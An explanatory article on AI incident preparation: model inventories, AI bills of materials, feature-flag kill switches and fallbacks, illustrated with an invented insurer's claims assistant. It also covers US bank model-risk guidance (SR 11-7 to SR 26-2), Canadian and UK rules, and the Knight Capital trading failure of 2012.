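# Preparing for AI incidents: model inventories, AI bills of materials and shutoff capabilities

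## What preparation means for an AI incident

Preparation is the work an organization does before an incident so that its people can respond to it. The idea comes from computer security, where response teams draw up phone lists, keep backups and agree on who decides what. Organizations that use artificial intelligence need the same preparation for a wider range of failures. An attacker may tamper with a model, but a chatbot may also start giving customers wrong answers without any attack. For AI, most of the preparation consists of finding out which AI systems the organization runs, recording what they are made of, and building the means to turn them off.

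The term "AI incident" has no widely accepted definition, according to a July 2025 guide from the security nonprofit OWASP that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) was still quoting. US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", or that violates a law or a security policy. Anthropic and Microsoft both objected to that definition in filings to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the standard guidance on computer security. They argued that it does not fit an AI agent (a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions) that has permission to act and does harm anyway, according to a summary of the filings by the Technology Policy Institute (2026).

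In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, defines an incident more broadly. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) counts any event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker, so a plan triggered only by an attack would have missed nearly all of them. Those cases came from public media reports and predate the wide use of chatbots, so the share today may well be different. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written by NIST staff, proposes one category for attacks on AI and another for harm from its misuse or malfunction, with separate guidance for each.

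### The four phases

The usual sequence for handling an incident comes from NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which security teams know by its number, SP 800-61. Its second revision, of 2012, divides the work into four phases:

1. **Preparation.** The organization sets up and trains a response team, gets it the tools it will need, and tries to keep the number of incidents down.
2. **Detection and analysis.** The team works out whether something has happened and how far it reaches.
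3. **Containment, eradication and recovery.** The team stops the damage from spreading, removes the cause and brings systems back, often returning to analysis on the way to check whether more machines are affected.
4. **Post-incident activity.** The team reviews what happened, and the lessons go into the next round of preparation.

For the first phase, the guide suggests smartphones, a war room, and a "jump kit", a case with an investigator's laptop and blank media that nobody may borrow from. The four items that matter most for AI are lists of critical assets, baselines of normal activity, hashes of critical files, and clean copies of software for restoring machines. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so a responder can use it to identify exact copies. An AI system needs some equivalent of all four, and each is harder to produce.

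NIST (2025) finalized Revision 3 in April 2025. It replaces the four phases with the six functions of NIST's wider security framework, and the old preparation phase becomes Govern, Identify and Protect. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and usually over within a day or two, but they are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months.

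Writers on AI incidents mostly keep the older phase names. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an open industry project, uses the new functions in its overview but the old phases for the workflow itself. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, written for privacy professionals, splits the third phase to make six stages. A checklist for AI incidents appeared in 2020, but Revision 3 of the official guide still does not presume that the defending organization uses AI, as Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

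### An invented insurer

An example makes the rest easier to follow. The insurer described here is invented, and so is everything that happens to it.

The insurer runs a claims assistant on its website. Customers describe what happened, and the assistant explains what their policy covers and passes the claim on. It has four parts.

The first is a hosted language model, which writes the replies. It runs on a supplier's computers, and the insurer's software exchanges text with it over the internet. The supplier is the developer, the party that trains a model. The insurer is the deployer, the party that puts a model to use in a product or workplace.

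The second part is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a language model before any user's message. In its two-page prompt, the insurer instructs the model to quote the policy's wording and never to promise a payment.

The third is a classifier, a smaller model that sorts incoming claims into those to pay quickly, those for a human claims handler and those to check for fraud. The insurer made it by training an open-weight model further on its own past claims. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does with its input. The classifier is therefore a fine-tune, a model made by training an existing one further on new data.

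The last part is a searchable store of policy documents. Before each reply, the software looks up passages that match the customer's question and adds them to the text it sends to the hosted model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

One Monday morning the assistant begins wrongly telling customers that their policies do not cover burst pipes. Every server is up, no alarm has gone off, and nobody has broken in. The error does not fit the federal definition of an incident well. It could arguably qualify because wrongly refusing a claim may break insurance law, but a security team watching for intruders would have no reason to look at it.

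### Three questions for the first hour

Microsoft says it puts containment before investigation and aims to reduce active harm within the first hour. It spends the next 24 hours looking for wider patterns, then takes as long as it needs to make repairs at the source. Brennen warns that understanding a failure in an AI system can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. So on that Monday the insurer's responder needs facts that do not depend on knowing the cause: which systems are affected, what they consist of, and how someone can stop them.

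**Which systems are affected?** The complaints are about the claims assistant, but the same hosted model may also draft letters for the renewals department, and call-centre staff may search the same store of documents. A model inventory would show this. It is the list an organization keeps of the AI models and systems it uses, builds or has recently retired, with their owners and uses. IAPP calls a complete inventory a critical first step, and the Coalition for Secure AI puts one first on its preparation list. A complete inventory includes shadow AI, which is AI used inside an organization without its approval or knowledge, such as a claims handler's private chatbot account.

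**What do they consist of?** For ordinary software, a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components and how they depend on each other in machine-readable form. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which official documents call an "SBOM for AI", extends this to models, datasets and their origins. Much of its value lies in recording provenance, meaning where a dataset or model came from and what was done to it. If the publisher of the open-weight model announces that its training data was faulty, the insurer can look up whether its classifier is derived from that model. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that such a record covers components and their provenance and does not directly help anyone detect abnormal behaviour in a running system.

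**How can someone stop them?** The insurer's engineers could have built a kill switch, a control made in advance that immediately stops a system or one of its functions. Engineers often build one with a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on or off in running software without releasing new code. With the right flag, the insurer could stop the assistant from answering questions about coverage and still let it take down customers' details. Claims would keep arriving, so the insurer also needs a fallback, such as a simpler program or a person, to do the work while the AI is off. It might show a plain web form and send every claim to a human handler. If the engineers suspect a recent change, they may prefer a rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of a model, prompt or program. Shutoff capability means the kill switch together with its fallback, rollback and the people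 authorized to use them.

Organizations can easily forget to decide who may shut a system down. Nelson and colleagues say an organization's policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down technology. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of labour for taking a model offline, engineers do the work, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers give advice. An insurer that has not settled this beforehand may spend the first hour of an incident looking for someone willing to switch off a service that customers are using.

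Shutting down AI components in a hurry can itself cause damage. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) describes Amazon Web Services customers who improvised. They killed an agent and corrupted data that other systems relied on, rolled back a model and broke the services built on it, or isolated a document store and took down production. By Saul's account, the containment did more damage than the attacker. Saul runs the company's incident response team for customers but gives no case counts, so this is a well-placed practitioner's impression. Saul proposes writing down, for each component, the ways to stop it, how each would disrupt the business and who may accept that disruption. Shutdown drills then test whether this information is correct.

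### Why ordinary asset lists are a poor guide

Most large organizations already keep lists of their hardware, software and services. Nelson and colleagues recommend updating these lists automatically and keeping them readily available to responders. But the insurer's list is of little use on the Monday of the burst pipes.

| Part of the claims assistant | What an ordinary asset list shows | What could have changed its behaviour |
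|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | A supplier and a service name | The supplier replaced or adjusted the model |
| System prompt | Usually nothing | An employee edited a sentence |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A server and its operating system | Engineers retrained it on mislabelled claims |
| Store of policy documents | A database, its version and its owner | Someone loaded an outdated policy |

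Asset lists track installed software, and nothing in the right-hand column requires the insurer to install new software. The lists work well for conventional programs, where a responder can replay the input, follow the code to the defect and patch it. Microsoft says that bad behaviour in AI can emerge from the interaction of training data, fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents, and that an investigation may never isolate one defect. Suppose an outdated policy has sat in the insurer's document store for a year. The old version of the hosted model mostly ignored it, but a new version takes retrieved text more literally. Neither the document nor the new model would have caused the trouble alone, so a responder who checks them one at a time could clear both.

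The hosted model is the hardest part to identify, because the insurer has no copy of it to hash. A hash can confirm within seconds that the classifier on the insurer's own server is the version its engineers approved. AI Investigations (2026), a small site that publishes playbooks for investigators, advises them to record the hosted model's exact name, version and web address at once, because providers update models silently and within weeks nobody can establish what was running. The site does not count how often this happens, but it is possible because the supplier can change the model on its own computers while the insurer's software stays the same. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends routinely logging the model's name and version, but if the supplier alters the model without changing either, the log will not show it. Alarms are unlikely to reveal the change either, since Microsoft says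 standard security monitoring does not capture unexpected behaviour after an update.

Asset lists also divide a system into the wrong units for containing an AI incident. Responders traditionally isolate a server, a network, an application or an account. The AI Safety Institute argues that this worked because the components of information systems were fairly fixed, and that the right unit is much harder to choose when behaviour arises from models, data and outside services together. In one of its cases, personal information gets into the documents that a model searches. If the operators cannot find and isolate the file containing it, they may have to shut down the whole system. The insurer would have the same problem with its outdated policy, because its asset list includes the database, which it can switch off, but not the document it needs to remove.

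The claims assistant also needs a key to reach the hosted model and an account that can read the claims database. Saul reports that such machine identities never appear in response teams' asset inventories, so the teams cannot tell what a stolen key gives access to or what will break when they cancel it. Saul also says that prompts, replies and model versions will not exist as evidence unless someone collected them before the incident.

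Proposals differ on how much of the established approach to incident response still applies to AI. In an abstract for a May 2026 workshop, printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Saul argues that responding to AI incidents is not a new discipline and that the familiar planning cycle applies to new assets, such as models, training data, document stores and agents' tools. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, in the same programme, also keeps the cycle but finds a weakness in every phase. Containment, in this view, used to act on segments of a network and now has to act on an agent's permissions. The AI Safety Institute proposes the largest change, in which AI systems observe and contain their own failures and get better at it with experience. It supports this with hypothetical scenarios, so there is little evidence to judge it by yet. The disagreement matters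 less for preparation, because all these proposals depend on records and controls created beforehand.

The deployer cannot make some of those records itself. In one of the institute's scenarios, a business's AI gives wrong instructions after another company fine-tuned it on mislabelled data. The developer of the base model insists that the model is fine, the company that fine-tuned it has no training logs, and the business suspends its use of AI without learning the cause. The insurer did its own fine-tuning and can keep its own logs, but it depends on the supplier for records of the hosted model. If the supplier has no duty to give notice of changes, the insurer may first learn of a new model when customers with burst pipes report problems. The insurer's best chance to secure version records, notice of changes and access to earlier versions is when it negotiates the contract.

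## Model inventories in banks, 2011 to 2026

Banks had to think about model inventories earlier than most businesses because their supervisors asked for them. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models, numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve and 2011-12 by the OCC. The guidance, which remained in place for fifteen years, listed what a bank should record about each model.

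The OCC's earlier guidance, from 2000, dealt with validation, meaning checks that a model performs as expected. By 2011 banks were using models to approve loans, value investments, measure risk and work out how much capital they needed. The OCC (2011) cited a decade of lessons from supervision, more complex financial products, and more ambitious uses of models, such as measuring the risk of a whole firm. The regulators were probably also thinking of the 2008 financial crisis. They warned that estimates of risk and loss can become too optimistic in good times, and they wanted banks to keep checking their models during those periods.

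The regulators' cover letter, which reached banks in the western states as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gave two main reasons why models do harm. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for a job that does not suit it. An inventory has to help with both, so it needs to cover how each model works and what people use it for.

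The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017 with technical changes, and its later copy, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), contains the full text. The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has one part that takes in data and assumptions, another that calculates, and a third that reports the result in a form the business can use. Some or all of the inputs could be a person's judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. A spreadsheet could qualify, and the regulators thought home-made spreadsheets particularly prone to model risk.

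The insurer with the claims assistant is not a bank, so none of this applies to it, but its engineers could use the same method. Its classifier would count as a model because it scores each claim for each of three routes. The hosted language model is a harder case because it calculates probabilities to choose its words but produces sentences, which are not obviously quantitative estimates. The regulators added in a footnote that methods outside the definition should also have "a rigorous control process", without saying that they belonged in the inventory.

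### The fields of an entry

The regulators offered the items below as general guidelines and accepted that the level of detail would vary with a model's complexity. The right-hand column shows how the insurer might describe its classifier.

| Field | What the bank records | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the model is for, and for which products | Sorts home-insurance claims into quick payment, claims handler or fraud check |
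| Usage | Actual or expected use | Every claim that arrives through the website |
| Restrictions | Limits on use | No commercial policies; no quick payment above $5,000 |
| Inputs | Their type and source | Customer's description, from the claims assistant; policy type and past claims, from the claims database |
| Components | Underlying parts, including other models | An open-weight language model, with its publisher and version |
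| Outputs | What the model produces and the intended use | Three scores; the claims software follows the highest |
| Condition | Whether the model works properly | Yes, except that it sends too many storm claims to the fraud team |
| Last update | When the model last changed | 5 October 2026, when a retrained version went into use |
| Exceptions | Departures from the bank's policy | Fraud route in use before its validation is complete; permission ends 30 November |
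| Responsible people | Names for development and validation | Head of claims (owner), lead data scientist (developer), risk analyst (validator) |
| Validation dates | Completed and planned | Payment route: 28 September 2026. Fraud route: due 30 November |
| Period of validity | How long the model should remain valid | Until 31 March 2027 or the next retraining |

Suppose honest customers' claims start piling up with the fraud team in late October. A responder can learn from this entry in a minute or two that the classifier changed on 5 October, that nobody has finished validating the fraud route, and whom to call. If many of the delayed claims concern commercial policies, someone has used the model outside its restrictions, and the model may be sound. The responder can also follow the inputs back to the claims database and the claims assistant, and the outputs forward to the software that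 acts on the scores.

The list lacks some details that an incident responder would want: the server the model runs on, a hash of the model file, how to switch the model off, and the fallback. It also omits the training data, although the regulators wanted developers to document that elsewhere, in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with the model could understand how it works. The regulators intended the inventory to help a bank judge its overall model risk rather than to support incident response.

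### Rules that help in an incident

Some inventory rules are more useful in an incident than the individual fields. The most important requires one specific party to keep a list for the whole firm, even if each line of business has its own. The regulators pointed out that models may depend on one another or share data and assumptions, so a single fault could affect several at once. If the insurer kept only separate lists, its claims and renewals departments might not notice that they share a hosted model.

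The list also covers models under development and models the bank has recently retired. The regulators did not explain why they included retired models or define "recently", but people may question a model's decisions after it is retired. If a customer complains in December about a claim that the classifier sent to the fraud team in September, the responder needs the entry for the version that ran in September. Engineers considering a rollback need the same entry to see why the company stopped using that version.

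Any variation of a model that needs its own validation gets its own entry, with cross-references to the others. If the insurer trained a second version of the classifier for motor claims, each entry would refer to the other, so a responder who found a fault in one would know to check the other. Developers of language models can easily make new versions, so this rule has stayed more relevant than most of the text.

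The regulators made each model's owner responsible for promptly identifying new or changed models, and told internal auditors to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete. The audit matters because owners have reasons not to report a model. A listed model needs validation, documentation and a review at least once a year, and the regulators observed that developers may not see the value of documentation. However, the regulators gave auditors no method for finding unreported models.

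Risk-control staff, who do not own the models, should have the authority to restrict their use. When validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should bar the model until it resolves them, or allow it only under very tight constraints. This settles in advance part of what Nelson and colleagues ask for, a named role with the power to disconnect technology, but it does not give that person the technical means to do so. The insurer's risk analyst could forbid the fraud route on Monday morning and still have to wait for an engineer to change the software.

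Under the last of these rules, a bank should have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable or the vendor can no longer support it, and should keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the contract ends or the vendor closes. The regulators offered less guidance on a vendor that stays in business but changes its model without announcing it. They expected vendors to update their products and disclose how well they perform, and they expected the bank to keep comparing the model's output with the bank's own results.

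### How complete the lists were

Outsiders can't easily tell how well banks followed these rules. Federal rules keep examiners' findings about individual banks confidential, and no public study seems to compare banks' inventories with the models they actually ran. In 2026 the agencies described keeping comprehensive information on models as "common industry practice", which suggests that most large banks have an inventory but gives little indication of what those inventories leave out.

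*SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), by the software vendor CIMCON, refers to growing evidence that most institutions are not ready for examiners' questions about AI. CIMCON has an interest in that conclusion, and a bank could be unready for those questions but still have a complete and accurate list of its credit models. Banks probably know their models better than most companies know theirs, because they have had fifteen years of official guidance, but that guidance does not show that a responder could rely on a bank's list to be complete.

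### The shorter guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies said they wanted to clarify the principles and let each bank fit its practices to its size and risks. They cut the passage on inventories from two paragraphs to two sentences and dropped several of the rules that would help in an incident.

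| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an inventory | Banks "should" keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Models on it | In use, under development or recently retired | In use or under development |
| Firm-wide list | A specific party keeps it | No rule |
| Variants | Separate entries with cross-references | No rule |
| Contents | The fields listed above | Enough information to understand the risks |
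| Completeness | Internal audit assesses it | No specific rule; audit generally looks at whether practices are rigorous and effective |
| Restricting a model | Control staff should have the authority | Limits on use are one possible control |
| Losing a vendor's model | Contingency plan | No rule |

The last row is based on the full text of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, whose section on vendors covers validating and monitoring their models but not losing them. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the agencies' separate 2023 guidance on all types of suppliers includes contingency planning. The agencies have also proposed new guidance on suppliers and extended the public comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

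A bank that built a good inventory under the old guidance has no reason to discard it, and may now spend less effort on models it considers immaterial. The agencies suggest that it may be enough to identify these models and monitor whether they become more important. But the current guidance no longer tells a bank building its first inventory what an entry should contain.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model, which now has to be a "complex" quantitative method. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

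The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do unusual business for their size. The FDIC's version of the old guidance set the threshold at $1 billion, also with an exception for smaller banks with significant or complex models.

SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but SR 26-2 is blunter about what that means. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore no longer fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance, for example by having no firm-wide inventory, and would have to show that weak control of models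 had made the bank's practices unsafe. That test is awkward to apply to inventories, because their value lies in being in place before anything goes wrong. Protiviti (2026), a consulting firm, expects regulators to intervene in fewer situations.

### Generative AI and agents fall outside

In another footnote, which attracted more attention, the agencies wrote that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (AI agents) are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. For tools outside its scope, the agencies said a bank's own risk management should determine the appropriate controls.

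If the insurer were a large American bank, this footnote would place only part of its claims assistant within the guidance's scope. The classifier would probably be in scope because it produces scores, although the open-weight model it is built on could also generate text. The hosted model that writes to customers would be out of scope. The guidance would therefore not apply to the component under most suspicion when the assistant tells people that burst pipes are not covered.

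The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence and opinions from the public before deciding what to do. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consultancy CRA in July, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not seem to have issued it by early December.

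Examiners did not wait for it and by June had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of the state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

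The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI in general, following an executive order that autumn. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). In it, the OCC advises examiners to consider what a system could do if it failed rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, a program that only follows rules does not count as a model.

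The OCC's framework also comes closer than SR 11-7 to the inventory a responder would want. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may document who or what can start a system, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person should suspend it. The inventory may link these limits to the system's owner, its provenance and the arrangements for operating without it. For the more consequential systems, the bank may also test how it would suspend them and what would replace them. Nearly all of this is worded as "may", and Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no requirements or expectations for banks.

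### Canada and the United Kingdom

Other regulators include AI in their guidance on models. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, so a Canadian version of the invented insurer would probably have to treat both the hosted model and the classifier as models.

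In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, which took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model closely resembles that of SR 11-7 but allows qualitative output, which removes most of the doubt about whether a system that writes text counts as a model. The authority also asks for a comprehensive inventory that helps the bank see how its models depend on one another. CRA calls the international approaches "increasingly divergent", and a bank that operates in the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States may find that the same chatbot counts as a model in the first two countries but falls outside the model guidance in the third.

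### Prudence or a gap

Defenders of the American exclusion point to the speed of the technology. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are changing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, but insists that banks must still face the risks. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), an article on the blog of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), presents the exclusion as the start of a consultation, not a retreat. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can manage without new rules because they already have tools for making sure that these systems operate safely.

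*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the guidance leaves a gap each bank now has to fill for itself. It focuses mainly on agentic AI. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

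The speed of change is a good argument against prescribing tests. In 2011, validators compared a model's forecasts with later results and reviewed each model about once a year, whereas a supplier can replace a hosted model several times a year. Speed is a much weaker argument for leaving these systems out of the inventory passage, because a bank can record that a chatbot exists, who owns it and which supplier's model it uses before settling how to validate it. The agencies could have kept that expectation while they consulted on the rest. The critics' reading becomes more plausible as the months pass without a request for information.

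The exclusion created only part of the gap. A program that writes sentences may never have counted as a model under the 2011 definition, so a bank could have followed SR 11-7 faithfully and still had no inventory entry for its chatbot. Banks that want such an entry now have to decide for themselves what goes in it, including whether a system prompt or an agent needs a separate entry.

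## Kill switches and feature flags before AI services, 2010 to 2017

Responders can use an inventory to identify which system to stop, but they also need a way to stop it. Web companies and trading firms had built controls for this years before either had chatbots to manage. Web companies used feature flags mainly to release new code gradually, and found that the same flags could switch off a faulty feature. In trading, regulators made some of the controls a legal requirement.

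### How a feature flag works

A feature flag is a condition in a program's code. When the program reaches it, it looks up the flag's current value and follows one of two paths. The insurer's engineers might write something like this:

```
if "answer-coverage-questions" is on:
    send the customer's question to the hosted model
otherwise:
    show the plain web form
```

Every server always holds both code paths, so the engineers can change what customers get without installing anything. *Feature Flag*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, advises guarding only the entry points that lead users to a feature, because checks scattered through the code are hard to maintain. That is sensible for a new feature, but a kill switch has to cover every entry point. If the call-centre software sends questions to the hosted model by its own route, a flag on the website will not stop those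 questions.

How fast anyone can change the value depends on where the program looks it up. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes the options. If the value is a setting that the program reads when it starts, someone has to restart the program to change it. Changing a value in a file usually means deploying the software again. If the value is in a database with a simple control page, an operator can change it while the program runs. Large sites use a configuration service, which automatically notifies every server of a change.

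*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) gives timings for a service of this last type. An engineer's change first went through automatic checks, review by a colleague and a trial on a few servers, which took about ten minutes. Saving the change to a shared store took five seconds, and passing it to the distribution service took another five. The change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 4.5 seconds. On each server, a small program called the proxy received the new value and kept a copy on disk. Facebook later built a replacement, described in *Location-Aware Distribution*, that was intended to reach millions of servers in under five seconds.

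The trial accounted for nearly all of the delay. It was there to catch faulty configuration changes, which are a major cause of outages, but ten minutes is a long time to wait for a kill switch. An organization needs to decide beforehand whether an emergency change may skip the trial.

Facebook's servers would keep using the configuration saved on disk even if every other part of the configuration service failed. That would keep the website running, but the saved copy might be out of date and nobody could change it, so the kill switches would stop working, possibly while other things were going wrong too. A server with no saved copy needs a default. Under OpenFeature, an open standard for feature flags, programmers choose the default that a program uses when it cannot get a value from the flag service.

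If the insurer's engineers chose "on" and the flag service failed after someone switched the assistant off, a server that restarted without a saved copy would begin answering coverage questions again. A default of "off" prevents this, but an outage of the flag service could then send customers to the web form unnecessarily. For a function that can wrongly turn people away, "off" is probably the better choice, because the form only takes them some time.

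### Release flags and operational flags

Hodgson distinguishes flags by how long they should last. A release flag hides unfinished work, and engineers should normally delete it within a week or two. An operational flag lets operators reduce or disable part of a system. Most of these are temporary too, but a few stay almost indefinitely as kill switches. Hodgson worked with an online retailer that kept flags so that it could disable many non-critical features of its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale.

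The same flag can control a release and later serve as a kill switch, so engineers can easily delete a kill switch by accident. The insurer's engineers might launch the claims assistant behind a release flag and delete the flag a month later, which is good practice for release flags but would remove the only quick way to turn the assistant off. To keep it, they need to reclassify the flag as operational, give it an owner and exempt it from the clean-up. Hodgson also recommends a plain description of what each flag does, to help an operator decide whether to use it during an outage, and some way to see which flags are on.

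The more common mistake is to keep flags that should have been removed. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced flags through the histories of two large open-source projects whose developers intend their flags to be temporary. Half the flags in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, lasted at least 734 days. In GitLab, a platform for software developers, half lasted at least 185 days.

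| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Still active in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Active for longer than any removed flag had lasted | 8 | 25 |

The Kubernetes totals for flags added and removed are too high because developers who reformatted or re-sorted the list made old flags look new. This did not affect the count of flags still active. Two projects can't represent all software, but companies also accumulate stale flags. Uber built Piranha, a tool that finds stale flags and removes them from the code. In about seventeen months, it helped 200 developers delete 1,381 flags, according to *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020).

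Most leftover flags only make code harder to read and test, but a flag is dangerous if it can still turn on code that no longer works.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the firm lost over $460 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

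The failure began in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. SMARS included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything started the function, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

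In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers reused the flag that had activated Power Peg, and meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. From 27 July they installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. An order carrying the flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

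Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account for trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

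Knight left the system connected while its technologists looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

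Hodgson cites Knight as a warning about badly managed flags, among other failures. Using a new flag or deleting Power Peg in 2003 would probably have prevented the incident. But the other failures also mattered a good deal, since the SEC thought that a second look at the installation or proper monitoring of the emails could also have averted it.

The rollback was reasonable, since SMARS had changed only days before. It failed partly because the staff did not know which code each server was running. Comparing hashes of the program files on the eight servers would have identified the one that differed within seconds. The staff also reversed only half of the change, restoring the old code while orders still used the flag with its new meaning. That combination was dangerous. An insurer that restores last month's system prompt but keeps this month's model could make the same kind of mistake, because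 nobody may ever have tested the two together.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped new orders even if nobody understood that Power Peg was causing them. Knight had an automatic stop that halted certain strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit. But it had no procedure for halting SMARS, and its technologists had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

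### The American market access rule

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was meant to prevent such errors. The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar market, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

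*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker to have controls that reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an inappropriate price or size or look like duplicates. The financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

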